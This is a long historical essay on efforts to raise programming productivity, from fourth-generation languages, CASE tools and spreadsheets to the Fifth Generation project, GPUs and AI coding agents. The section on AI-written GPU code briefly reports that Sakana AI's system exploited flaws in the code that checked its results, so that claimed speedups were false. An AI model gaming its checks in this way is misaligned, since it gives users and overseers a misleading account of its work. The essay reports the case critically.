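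James Martin, a computing consultant, gave the movement its slogan with his book *Application Development Without Programmers*. In its preface, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in a blog post of the same name, Martin wrote that computers had become cheaper than people. He added that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work at least partly without them. A similar cost comparison had persuaded people to adopt FORTRAN, and each fall in the price of computers strengthened the case for tools that used more machine time to save people's time. Martin expected many programmers to resist.

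According to a retrospective on the 1980s by Tech Monitor, a trade news service, vendors' sales staff told COBOL programmers that technical users would soon replace them and build complex applications ten times as fast. Brooks doubted that any single development could bring a gain that large within a decade.

### How the new tools worked

An example in Information Builders' *FOCUS Language*, a manual page for a widely used 4GL, is a report of salaries by department. In a language such as COBOL, the programmer has to spell out roughly these steps:

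1. Open the file.
2. Sort it by department.
3. Read a record, or go to step 9 if none are left.
4. Pick out the salary and the department.
5. Add the salary to the running totals.
6. Move the figures to their places on the output line.
7. Write the line.
8. Go back to step 3.
9. Write the totals for the whole report.
10. Close the file and stop.

Each step takes one or more COBOL statements, and the programmer must also describe the file and the layout of the report. The FOCUS version is four lines long:

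```
TABLE FILE filename
SUM SALARY COLUMN-TOTAL
BY DEPARTMENT
END
```

The first line specifies a table from a particular file. The second adds up the salaries and puts a grand total at the bottom, and the third produces one row per department. FOCUS opens the file and reads, sorts and adds the data without further instruction. The user can group the report by office instead by changing one word. But someone must already have described the file to FOCUS so that it can find the salaries.

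The saving applies only when the desired result fits a form the language provides. For larger applications, FOCUS users had to add step-by-step instructions to control which requests ran and when. The usual technical term for such languages was "nonprocedural", but Corcoran and Macmillan observed that this was partly a marketing phrase, because many of them contained procedural code.

Unusual tasks could take much longer in a 4GL than in a conventional language. A study of 22 products by the analysts Martin Butler and Robin Bloor, summarised in Tech Monitor, found that 4GLs were impressive on common routines, such as updating a file, but often failed on anything non-standard. One user spent two weeks forcing a 4GL to print a bar code, which would have taken an hour in a conventional language. If the tool cut ordinary jobs from ten hours to one, that user would have needed about nine such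 jobs to make up the lost time.

One language of this kind did conquer the industry. Corcoran and Macmillan gave an example in SEQUEL, an early form of the database language SQL, which asks for the hourly fees of all lawyers in New Jersey:

```
SELECT HOUR-FEE
FROM LAWYERS
WHERE HOMESTATE = NEW JERSEY
```

SQL became the standard language for retrieving information from databases, but its heaviest users turned out to be professional programmers, who write SQL queries inside programs written in other languages.

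With a CASE tool, an analyst would begin the salary report by drawing diagrams. One would have a box for employees, a box for departments and a line showing that each employee belongs to one department. Another would show salary records flowing into a step that totals them. The tool stored the diagrams' contents in a central dictionary and reported inconsistencies, such as a field that appeared in a report but had no definition. "Front-end" tools did only this work. "Back-end" tools generated the database and the program code, often in COBOL, and "integrated" CASE tools did both.

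Diagrams show how the parts of a system relate, but they are poorly suited to stating exceptions. A rule that excludes staff who left during the year, for example, has to be stated as precisely as in COBOL. The software developer Ivan Turkovic argues that CASE diagrams were just another programming language, made of boxes and arrows, and that getting the specification right was at least as hard as writing the code. The diagrams also went out of date whenever programmers edited the generated code by hand. Tech Monitor noted this weakness in a Computer Associates product, which generated ordinary program code but could not carry changes in that code back to the original description.

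### Results against COBOL

Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, solved one problem in COBOL and in two 4GL tools for personal computers, dBase III and PC/Focus. Both 4GL programs were shorter than the COBOL program, but while the dBase III program took less time to develop, the PC/Focus program took longer. The COBOL program ran clearly faster than both.

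A single application is weak evidence, and two readers objected in the same journal. Mresse (1988), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, questioned the experiment's design and rejected any conclusion that 4GLs had no advantage. Misra and Jalics replied that they had not suggested 4GLs were unnecessary. Sheidler (1988), who worked for the maker of PC/Focus, answered their claim that the product needed a roundabout solution with a 31-line example of the same application. The exchange suggests that the results depended a good deal on how well the programmer knew the tool, which weakens both the experiment as a test of the language and the claim that newcomers could use it immediately.

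Reports from companies disagree even more. *Productivity in the Fourth Generation* (Green, 1984), based on interviews at six organisations, reported that fourth-generation methods were raising productivity severalfold. Because Green chose success stories, these cases show what was possible rather than what a typical buyer got.

*Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members* (Woodward, 1989) analysed three years of project data that the British consultancy Butler Cox collected from subscribing firms. According to Tech Monitor, projects that used 4GLs and software engineering tools often had lower productivity and poorer technical quality than projects that used traditional methods. Andy Milner, who ran the programme, blamed the way managers introduced and relied on the tools, not the tools themselves. The only technique with unqualified success was the structured walkthrough, which needs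 no software and consists of a meeting where colleagues inspect each other's work.

These data show only correlations, and a firm might have tried new tools on its most troubled projects. The productivity measure was meant to adjust for project size, but Woodward found that smaller projects scored lower on it, so firms that reserved 4GLs for small jobs may have looked less productive than they were. I put more weight on the lack of a large average gain than on the apparent loss.

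The gain was hard to find because coding was a small share of total cost. A Ready Systems survey quoted by Tech Monitor put coding at 7% of a project's lifetime cost, analysis and design at 11%, testing at 15% and maintenance at 67%. By Amdahl's law, free coding would cut the total cost by a factor of only 1.08. Excluding maintenance, coding is 21% of the cost and the limit rises to 1.27. To approach a factor of ten, a 4GL would have had to shrink testing and maintenance too. Some vendors implied that buyers could also skip much of the analysis and design, but Butler and Bloor thought these stages deserved more effort.

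Early 4GL programs were also notoriously slow and needed a lot of memory. Users who could request their own reports sometimes requested ones that took so much computer time that everyone else on a shared mainframe had to wait. Around 1990, COBOL still accounted for over 40% of the systems that American developers were producing. 4GLs had nevertheless found a place in reporting and database work without displacing programmers, and combined sales of databases and their languages were expected to be about $3 billion in 1990.

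### CASE tools left on the shelf

CASE was less successful, because firms often bought the tools and then did not use them. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) brings together surveys of their use. In one, 70% of CASE tools and techniques had no users a year after their introduction, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used but not to capacity. In another, only 24% of 63 leading organisations used CASE. One organisation had left 80 to 90% of its CASE packages unused.

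Kemerer's explanation was the learning curve. Performance fell at first because staff were learning a tool and often a new design method at the same time, whereas managers had expected it to stay level and then rise. An industry newsletter told buyers to plan for productivity 50% lower for six months, equal to the old level for the next six, and 30 to 50% higher after that.

Under that forecast, a team would lose three months' worth of work in the first half-year and recover none of it in the second. If productivity then improved by 30%, the team would break even 22 months after adoption. At 50%, it would break even after 18 months. A manager who judged the tool by its first project would have seen only the loss. Even the final 50% gain would be far smaller than a tenfold improvement.

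The newsletter's figures were a guess. Kemerer found no published measurements of the learning curve, and other forecasts of the time needed to return to normal productivity ranged from six months to more than two years. However, over a third of the back-end users in one survey claimed full proficiency within one or two months.

Large buyers also doubted the products. Butler Cox (1991) reported that the software supplier Dun & Bradstreet had spent a year evaluating more than 100 CASE tools without finding one robust enough for building its future packages. Its complaints included too little improvement in quality and development time. BP Oil had replaced one CASE product with another, and British Gas was reviewing one of the biggest CASE deals up to then.

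### Why a spreadsheet is a programming language

Dan Bricklin, a business student at Harvard, and the programmer Bob Frankston released VisiCalc for the Apple II computer in 1979. It copied the ruled paper that accountants used. Each box, or cell, could hold a label, a number or a formula that referred to other cells.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price | 10 |
| 2 | Units sold | 500 |
| 3 | Cost per unit | 6 |
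| 4 | Revenue | `=B1*B2` |
| 5 | Total cost | `=B2*B3` |
| 6 | Profit | `=B4-B5` |

The spreadsheet shows a profit of 2,000. If the user changes the price to 11, it recalculates revenue as 5,500 and then profit as 2,500. On paper, the user would have to work out which figures depended on the price and redo them in the right order.

Building a spreadsheet is programming in every practical sense. Cells are variables, formulas are instructions, and an `IF` formula chooses between two results. The computer works out the order of the steps from the links between cells, so the user only has to state relationships, which is what the promoters of 4GLs wanted.

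Nardi and Miller (1990), two researchers at Hewlett-Packard, interviewed eleven spreadsheet users at home and at work for *The spreadsheet interface*. Beginners needed only two ideas, that a cell can stand for a quantity and that a formula can relate one cell to others. To add eight numbers, they wrote `SUM(C1:C8)`. In a conventional language they would have needed a loop, a counter and a variable to hold the running total. Most of the users used fewer than ten functions.

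One of them, an accountant the researchers called Jennifer, had used spreadsheets for about five years in a responsible job. She could write nested conditions and link several sheets, but had never learned to repeat an operation over a range of cells, a gap that would leave a programmer hardly able to work in COBOL.

The grid also meant that users didn't have to design a structure for their data or program a screen to show it, and they could see every intermediate result as they worked. Many started with little more than a goal, such as deciding how much house they could afford, and worked out which quantities mattered as they filled in the table.

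Spreadsheets may have saved the most effort by sparing users from having to tell programmers what they wanted. Another user, Jeremy, had to build business plans for joint ventures and had programmers available to help. Jeremy found it easier to work alone than to keep explaining what was needed, because building the model was how Jeremy learned which variables mattered. In Brooks's terms, working out which variables matter is essential work. The spreadsheet left that work to Jeremy but removed the delay and misunderstanding that arise when one person decides what a program must do and another writes it.

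Two later products applied similar ideas beyond tables. HyperCard, which Apple began including with Macintosh computers in 1987, let people build stacks of on-screen cards and attach short scripts to buttons. Microsoft's Visual Basic (1991) let them draw a program's windows with a mouse and write code only for what should happen when somebody clicked or typed. Both removed the labour of programming a graphical screen, but users still had to write step-by-step instructions as soon as a program did anything unusual. Visual Basic became a standard tool for professional programmers, and in 1993 Microsoft put a version of it inside Excel for tasks that formulas could not handle.

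### Sales and numbers of users

VisiCalc sold roughly 700,000 copies in about six years. Its successor, Lotus 1-2-3, went on sale for the IBM PC in 1983. Lotus had planned for about $1 million of revenue that year and took in $53 million. Microsoft's Excel followed in 1985 and overtook Lotus in the 1990s as offices moved to Windows. *Twinkling lights and nested loops*, another study by Nardi and Miller, reports that personal computer users bought about five million spreadsheet programs between 1986 and the end of the 1980s, more than any other type of software except text editors.

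Estimates of how many users were programmers depend heavily on the definition. The software economist Barry Boehm predicted in 1995 that the United States would have 55 million "end-user programmers" by 2005. Christopher Scaffidi, Mary Shaw and Brad Myers re-examined the figure in *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* and found that it really counted business computer users, and assumed that the rate of computer use would not change. They made a new forecast for 2012 from official employment projections:

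| Group in American workplaces, forecast for 2012 | Number |
|---|---|
| People who use a computer at work | 90 million |
| People who use spreadsheets or databases | over 55 million |
| People who would describe themselves as programmers | over 13 million |
| Professional programmers | under 3 million |

The 55 million are only potential programmers, because some of them type numbers into sheets that other people built. The 13 million are perhaps a better lower bound, and they still outnumber the professionals by more than four to one. Ko, Abraham and colleagues concluded in *End User Software Engineering* that most programs are written by people with expertise in other fields, such as teachers who write grading spreadsheets.

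The old estimate that the economy would need as many programmers as California had people, about 24 million, now looks less foolish. The number of professional programmers never came near that, but the number of people who write some formulas at work may well have. The demand was real, and people in other jobs met much of it.

### Errors in spreadsheets

Most of these people tested very little. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii spent decades collecting audits of working spreadsheets and experiments in which volunteers built spreadsheets from written problems. He summarises them in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) and *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016).

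| Evidence | Spreadsheets | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Field audits, 1987 to 2000 | 367 | 24% |
| Field audits, 1997 to 2000 only | 54 | 91% |
| Intensive inspections, from the 2016 review | 85 | 94% |
| Laboratory experiments, from the 2000 review | 1,170 | 51% |

The 24% comes mostly from one audit of 273 spreadsheets, which counted an error only if it was large enough to justify a demand for more tax. Later auditors checked more thoroughly and found far more errors.

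The famous 94% figure needs careful interpretation. *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), a review of 35 years of research, took it from earlier work and did not audit new spreadsheets. The 85 spreadsheets behind Panko's figure came mainly from commercial auditors. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) points out that such samples may be biased, either because somebody already suspected the spreadsheets or because they were especially useful and had been checked more. Studies also differ in how they define a significant error.

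Many errors do little harm. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) separates errors that change a result from those that have no numerical effect. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two experienced auditors whom Panko interviewed independently estimated that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". That is far below 94%, but at that rate a company with thousands of spreadsheets would still have hundreds with serious errors.

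Mistakes are rare in any one formula, but they accumulate along chains of formulas. If each formula has an independent probability p of being wrong, the probability that a result depends on at least one wrong formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of different formulas behind it. With an error rate of 1%, that is 22% for 25 formulas and 63% for 100. Panko's 14 laboratory studies had an average error rate of 3.9% of cells, which raises the probability for 100 formulas to 98%.

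Professional programmers make mistakes at almost the same rate. In four large sets of industrial code inspections, Panko found errors in 1.9 to 3.7% of lines. Experience with spreadsheets didn't help much either. In one experiment, business students with at least 250 hours of practice building spreadsheets did not have significantly different error rates from undergraduates.

The two groups differ in how much they test. Software companies put about a third of their development effort into formal testing, and reduce errors to 0.1 to 0.3% of lines. At 0.2%, a chain of 100 formulas would contain a mistake 18% of the time. Spreadsheet users rarely test formally, partly because they don't think they need to. In one of Panko's experiments, the typical participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of participants had made one. A quick look at the results isn't enough either.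 In nine experiments on inspecting spreadsheets, people found an average of 60% of the errors, and they missed many more of the complicated ones.

Some of the spreadsheet's apparent productivity therefore came from leaving out work. If testing takes a third of the effort, a person who skips it finishes 1.5 times as fast with the same skill and tools. That may be sensible for a throwaway calculation, but when researchers examined 402 non-trivial spreadsheets in one organisation, staff rated 46% of them important or very important.

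### Bookkeepers and accountants

Many clerks had spent much of their time adding columns of figures and redoing the sums after a change, and the spreadsheet automated this work. The radio programme *Planet Money* estimated in 2015 that the US had lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 for accountants.

A plausible reason for the growth is that faster recalculation increased the demand for analysis. Once a new version of a budget took a minute instead of a clerk's full day, managers asked for more versions, to see the effect of higher interest rates or a later opening date, and somebody had to build and interpret the models. The estimate cannot isolate the spreadsheet's effect, however, because accounting packages and payroll services also replaced clerks, and total US employment grew by about half over the period.

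### Why spreadsheets spread faster

The most important difference was probably how soon the buyer benefited. Nardi and Miller thought the spreadsheet's greatest advantage was that it motivated people, because a few hours' work gave them a simple model of a problem they cared about. Under the newsletter's forecast, a CASE team would have waited at least a year and a half to come out ahead.

Adopting a spreadsheet was also a smaller decision than adopting CASE. One manager could buy a spreadsheet program for a few hundred dollars and abandon it without embarrassment. CASE required a company to choose a supplier, retrain its staff and change how it designed systems, so a failure was expensive and visible. A new spreadsheet seldom had to work with existing programs, while Dun & Bradstreet found cross-platform consistency to be one of the weaknesses of CASE tools.

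Slow execution also mattered less on personal computers. A 4GL report on a mainframe took processor time from other users' work, but a spreadsheet recalculation on a personal computer used a processor that would otherwise have sat idle. FORTRAN had needed an exceptionally good compiler to win over users of expensive machines. Spreadsheet makers could let their programs waste some computer time, as Martin had foreseen.

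The spreadsheet's limited purpose also helped it. Its makers presented it as a better version of accounting paper, and users found other uses themselves, from scientific data to simple databases. Vendors sold 4GLs as a replacement for COBOL, so buyers tried them on payroll systems and bar codes and judged them by how well they handled the hardest parts of that work.

Like spreadsheets, tools that let people without programming skills build apps by describing them to an AI have a low price and reward users quickly, but their workings are harder to see. A spreadsheet user can click on any number and see the formula behind it, while a person who asks for an app in English may not be able to read any of its code. Even in spreadsheets, users had trouble following the links between cells, and several people Nardi and Miller interviewed traced them with pencil and paper.

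### Missing from the software statistics

Spreadsheets appear in official figures mostly as sales of Lotus 1-2-3 and Excel. A budget model that an accountant builds adds nothing to measured software output, because it isn't sold and the official estimate of in-house software counts only programmers and systems analysts. It also doesn't appear in databases of software projects or in the public code repositories that researchers now search for commits.

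The missing output is large. Panko's 2016 review cites a study of 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas from the energy company Enron, made public during legal proceedings. They contained 20.3 million formula cells, or about 2,200 each. Another survey found 65,806 spreadsheets on the department servers of two organisations, with an average of over 4,000 formulas each, or more than 260 million in total. Users copy most formulas down a column or across a row. If only one in a hundred was original, these two organisations had still written about 2.6 million distinct formulas, each roughly comparable to a line of code.

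Official figures on software productivity leave out both the hours people spend writing spreadsheet formulas and what they make in that time. If the 55 million American users in the 2012 forecast each spent one hour a week writing formulas, that would total 55 million hours a week, compared with about 120 million for three million professionals working 40 hours each. The official figures therefore cannot be used to tell whether the spreadsheet produced a tenfold rise in useful software per hour for the jobs it suited.

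## Parallel computers, from the Fifth Generation project to GPUs

Compilers, fourth-generation languages and spreadsheets all ran on ordinary computers. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to make programming easier by changing the computer itself. The project combined parallel computing, which splits a calculation among many processors working at the same time, with logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. It built most of what it had planned, yet few people program that way today. Parallel hardware changed programming only decades later, through chips designed for video games.

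### The aims of the Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up a research institute, ICOT, for the Fifth Generation project and staffed it mostly with engineers on loan from computer makers. According to Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leading researchers, the goal was a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). An inference is roughly one application of a rule. The project's first machine, which ran in December 1983, made about 30,000 per second, according to Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*. The plan therefore required a speedup of at least 3,000 times.

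Gaines thought the deeper motive was a coming surplus of chips. Only consumers could buy enough computers to absorb it, and most consumers lacked the skill to use one. They would need computers that understood speech and ordinary language. They would also want more custom programs than professional programmers could write, so some form of automatic programming would be necessary. James Martin had argued for fourth-generation languages on similar grounds. Popular accounts were more ambitious. Atari Archives' *Fifth Generation* describes a machine a hundred times faster than a Cray supercomputer, with AI software that would let users give orders in English instead of writing programs.

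The plan alarmed other countries. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and Europe started its ESPRIT programme, as *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) recounts.

### How logic programs would use many processors

The project based its software on Prolog, a logic programming language from the early 1970s. Kowalski (1982), in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, explained the idea with examples from classes for children aged ten and over. These lines describe a bicycle:

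```
wheel part-of bicycle
brake-set part-of bicycle
tyre part-of wheel
x part-of z if x part-of y and y part-of z
```

The last line is a general rule that any part of a part is also part of the whole. A user can then ask for every x that is part of a bicycle without describing how to search for it.

Kowalski saw two ways to use parallel machines here. Different processors can simultaneously try several rules that might answer a question, and they can also simultaneously check the conditions of a single rule. Trying rules in parallel is fairly easy, and a Tokyo group had already done it on an experimental machine with 16 small processors for the calculation and eight for communication.

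Checking conditions at the same time is harder when they share an unknown. Suppose the question is what Mary wants that Bob also supplies. One processor might find that Mary wants a bicycle while another finds that Bob supplies a wheel. These results do not form an answer, because the item must be the same in both. The processors must therefore exchange results as they work, which takes time and can cancel the gain from sharing the job.

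Even on one processor, the programmer could not ignore the order of the steps. When asked for the parts of a bicycle, Kowalski's Prolog system printed "wheel" and "brake-set" and then ran forever without reaching "tyre". Rewriting the rule with a separate name for indirect parts fixed the problem, but understanding why required knowing how Prolog searches. Kowalski conceded that this defeated the purpose of teaching people to think only about what is true. Users of fourth-generation languages had met the same difficulty whenever a task did not fit the built-in forms.

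### Results and criticism

The Fifth Generation project ran for 11 years, one longer than planned, and cost MITI about 54 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to $416.5 million and counts around 100 young engineers. They built several parallel machines, a new programming language called KL1, and an operating system written in it. In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, two Swedish visitors, Haridi and Sundstrom, judged that ICOT had delivered nearly everything it promised, and on time. They credited the project with proving that parallel processing helps with irregular symbolic problems as well as arithmetic. The machines were still short of the top of the speed range, a billion inferences per second, which Furukawa expected a future machine to reach.

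The *New York Times* was far more critical in June 1992. Its story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and produced nothing that Japan's computer industry wanted. Both verdicts seem right. The machines worked, but very few people outside the project had a reason to use them. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist who had worked with ICOT and admired it, wrote that its applications had shown the approach to be practical but not superior.

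One of several causes was the language. Furukawa reported that Prolog had no way to express concurrency, meaning several activities that proceed together and depend on each other. KL1 solved this with committed choice, in which a process picks a rule whose conditions hold and permanently discards the alternatives. That made parallel programs manageable, but it removed the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive. The switch also turned some of the project's own work into legacy software within a few years. Haridi and Sundstrom noted that much of ICOT's early work on natural language was in the older Prolog style, and that the project could not use it effectively after the switch.

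Ordinary computers also improved too fast for ICOT's specialised machines to compete. Haridi and Sundstrom dated the industry's turn from specialised to general-purpose hardware to 1985, and thought that ICOT had been too inflexible to follow. According to Furukawa's figures, the speed of a single ICOT processor on sequential work quadrupled every three years, or doubled every 18 months. Conventional chips were improving at about the same rate, and their makers could spread the cost over far more customers.

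The software ran properly only on ICOT's own machines, so few outsiders could try it. The institute lent some machines to other laboratories, which made little use of them. It planned to release the first version for ordinary UNIX computers in September 1993, after the main project had ended, and that version would use only one processor. Shapiro added that ICOT's staff had built their applications in an artificial setting, and that useful programs come from people who need them. He proposed giving outside groups about 50 grants totaling 500 million yen a year, less than a tenth of what the project had been spending annually.

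Existing software would have been a barrier even if the machines had been cheap. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes this problem in TRON, a separate Japanese plan for a new family of computers. TRON was technically excellent, but users had invested so much in their existing programs that few firms seemed likely to rewrite them. The paper also examines FASET, a project that tried to generate programs from formal statements of users' requirements. FASET had little impact because its method worked only for very restricted applications.

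Logic programming survived as a speciality. Some later Prolog systems automatically found work to run in parallel, and SICStus Prolog, which began in this research, was still a commercial product in 2022. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* counts these efforts as successful research, but they reached only a small part of the software industry.

### The end of faster single processors

Most programmers could ignore parallel machines because ordinary processors kept getting faster, and an unchanged program would run twice as fast on the next computer. In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, Sutter (2005) told programmers that this was ending and called concurrency the biggest change in software development since object-oriented programming, which became dominant in the 1990s. The same year, Sutter and James Larus observed in ACM Queue that people had promoted concurrency as the future for 30 years while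 mainstream developers ignored it.

Heat limited how fast a processor could run. A chip's power use grows with its clock rate and with the square of its voltage. For decades, makers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so they could raise the clock rate without overheating the chip. By about 2004 they could hardly lower the voltage further, because the transistors leaked too much current. Memory speed had also fallen far behind processor speed, and engineers were running out of ways to speed up a single processor by overlapping its instructions.

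*The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, a 2006 report by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, called the combined limits on power, memory speed and instruction-level parallelism a brick wall. From 1986 to 2002, the speed of a single processor had doubled every 18 months. By 2006 it was a third of what that trend would have produced, and the researchers thought the next doubling might take five years. Over a decade, doubling every 18 months gives a hundredfold gain, while doubling every five years gives a fourfold gain.

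Chip makers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. If lowering the clock rate by 20% also allows the voltage to drop by 20%, a core uses about half the power (0.8 × 0.8² ≈ 0.51). Two such cores can then do 1.6 times the work of the original for about the same heat, if the program can keep both busy. The Berkeley researchers stressed that chip makers did this to escape problems nobody could solve, not because of a breakthrough in parallel programming. David Patterson, one of the researchers, told HPCwire's *Confronting Parallelism* that the industry's move was like throwing a long pass with nobody yet running to catch it.

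### Why parallel programs are hard to write

Some calculations are easy to split among cores. Eight cores can add up a million numbers by each adding an eighth of the list, after which one core adds the eight subtotals. Other calculations contain dependencies, where one step needs the result of the step before. The balance of a savings account in March depends on the balance in February, so a core assigned to March must wait for the core working on February.

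Shared data cause subtler problems. Suppose two cores each record the sale of one item from a stock of ten. Each must read the number, subtract one and write the result back. If both read 10 before either writes, both write 9, and the record shows one item more than the shop has. The two cores' steps can interleave in 20 orders, and only two give the right answer, those in which one core finishes before the other starts.

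Programmers prevent this with locks, which make the second core wait until the first has finished. But too many locks leave cores idle, and if two cores each hold a lock that the other needs, both wait forever. These errors are hard to find because the order of events changes from run to run, so a program may pass every test and then fail once a month.

By Amdahl's law, the part of a program that must run serially limits how much extra cores can speed it up. If that part is 5% of the work, the program runs 5.9 times faster on eight cores and at most 20 times faster on any number of cores.

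Most business programmers adapted to multicore chips without learning much parallel programming. A web server can handle each customer's request on a different core because the requests hardly affect each other, and the database manages the locks. A few specialists did the parallel programming once, inside the server and the database, and everyone else reused it.

### How much speed ordinary code leaves unused

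Multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices, is a standard example in courses on program speed. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) gives timings from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

| Version of the program | Running time in seconds | Speed compared with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
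| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| C, with the loops in a different order | 178 | 118 |
| The same, with the compiler's optimisation switched on | 55 | 385 |

The job took almost six hours in Python and less than a minute in the fastest version. Reordering the loops made the C program 6.5 times faster because the computer then read neighbouring numbers from memory, which a good FORTRAN programmer would have arranged in 1957. None of these versions split the work between cores, and even the fastest reached only 0.3% of the machine's peak speed.

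Charles Leiserson and colleagues took the exercise further in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (*Science*, 2020). On their computer, the C version ran 47 times as fast as the Python version. They then spread the work over 18 cores, arranged the data to suit the chip's fast memory and used instructions that process several numbers at once. The final version ran about 63,000 times as fast as the Python version and finished in under half a second.

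This example is close to a best case. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) warns that Python is completely unsuited to the problem, so the comparison exaggerates the gain. Working programmers rarely write this code, because one line of Python can call a library that experts have already tuned.

People also left some of the speed unused by choice. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, lists properties that matter more than performance, such as correctness, reliability and ease of maintenance, and explains that performance can be traded for them. As computers improved, programmers gave up much of the added speed to use languages that were quicker to write. Faster machines therefore raised productivity gradually, and much of that gain has already happened.

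### From graphics chips to AI that writes code

A graphics processing unit (GPU) calculates the colours of millions of points on a screen. Each point needs nearly the same calculation and few points depend on their neighbours, so the chip can divide the work among hundreds or thousands of simple cores. Video game players bought these chips in large numbers. Gaines had argued in the 1980s that consumers would have to pay for the next generation of hardware, and listed high-resolution graphics and the simulation of fantasy worlds among its uses.

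Scientists who wanted to use GPUs for other work at first had to disguise their calculations as drawing. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, which lets programmers write GPU code in a form of C. In ordinary C, a loop adds two lists of numbers:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
```

The core of the CUDA version has no loop:

```
__global__ void add(float *a, float *b, float *c, int n) {
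    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}
```

The GPU runs many copies of this function at once, and the second line determines which pair of numbers each copy adds. The programmer must also write code that copies the lists to the GPU's memory, launches the function and copies the answer back. CUDA made GPUs much easier to program, but a CUDA program still took more work to write than a plain loop, though it ran faster.

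The large gain from parallel hardware came in neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions of numbers. They spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result can be computed independently of the others. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.2 million images, using two gaming GPUs for five to six days. In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, AlexNet's first five guesses missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Each GPU had 512 cores, so the two had about as many cores as the planned Fifth Generation prototype had processors, though each core was much simpler than an ICOT processor. The basic methods for training such networks dated from the 1980s.

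Language was harder to split among processors because the neural networks then in use read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, compares all the words at once during training, which let GPUs train much larger networks on much more text. That text included a great deal of program code, and in 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, offered programmers a preview of Copilot, an assistant built on such a network.

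| Year | Step | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Nvidia releases CUDA | – |
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the image-recognition contest | 5 |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | 5 |
| 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot | 4 |
| 2025 | Coding agents come into wide use | 4 |

For the first 14 years of this sequence, GPUs did little to help people write ordinary software faster. They made some programs run faster, and researchers used one class of those programs to build systems that write code. Each step required new ideas and a great deal of data as well as the hardware. The Fifth Generation's planners correctly predicted that parallel machines would help people instruct computers in everyday language, but they were wrong about the software and about three decades too early.

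This history suggests that a new machine architecture alone is unlikely to cause a sudden rise in productivity. A forecaster in 2007 who correctly predicted how fast GPUs would become would still have had no good way to predict Copilot.

### Can AI rewrite old programs for parallel machines?

Capable coding agents might change this. Old software kept firms from adopting TRON, and a shortage of people who can write parallel code has left much modern hardware idle. The hardware is already in place, so if agents can rewrite old programs cheaply, those obstacles could disappear within a few years.

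Cheaper programming can make a rewrite worthwhile. Suppose a programmer who costs $100 an hour needs two eight-hour days to rewrite the Python matrix program, and an hour on the machine costs $1. Each run then saves less than $6, so the $1,600 of work pays for itself only after about 275 runs. If an agent can do the same work for $10, the rewrite pays for itself after two runs.

Rewriting also suits agents better than most programming does. Somebody has already decided what the program must do, which Brooks considered the essential work. The old version serves as a specification, and the agent can check the new version's answers against it. But comparing a few runs will miss errors that depend on the order of events, like the lost sale in the stock example. Splitting a long sum between cores can also change how the computer rounds it, so two correct versions may disagree slightly.

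Early evidence on AI-written GPU code was mixed. KernelBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers published in early 2025, tests whether models can write fast GPU code for 250 machine learning tasks. The best models matched the standard PyTorch library on fewer than a fifth of them. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said made such code 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that one of the most impressive results ran slower than the original, and Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited flaws in the code that checked the results. Both cases predate the much more capable agents of 2026.

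Google DeepMind reported a smaller but more solid gain in May 2025. Its agent AlphaEvolve sped up by 23% a matrix routine used in training the Gemini models, which cut total training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken only about a twentieth of that time.

A striking recent case is the factoring of RSA numbers. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product forms a key. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge (Scientific American). The February 2020 record was a number of 829 bits (binary digits). Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, according to a note on one of its prime factors (Gudipati 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a number of 896 bits.

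PostQuantum.com's September 2026 article on the second record reports that Lu and Weis both used coding agents. Lu used Devin, made by Lu's employer, Cognition, and Weis used Anthropic's Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines.

The difficulty of a number N grows, for the best method known on ordinary computers, roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

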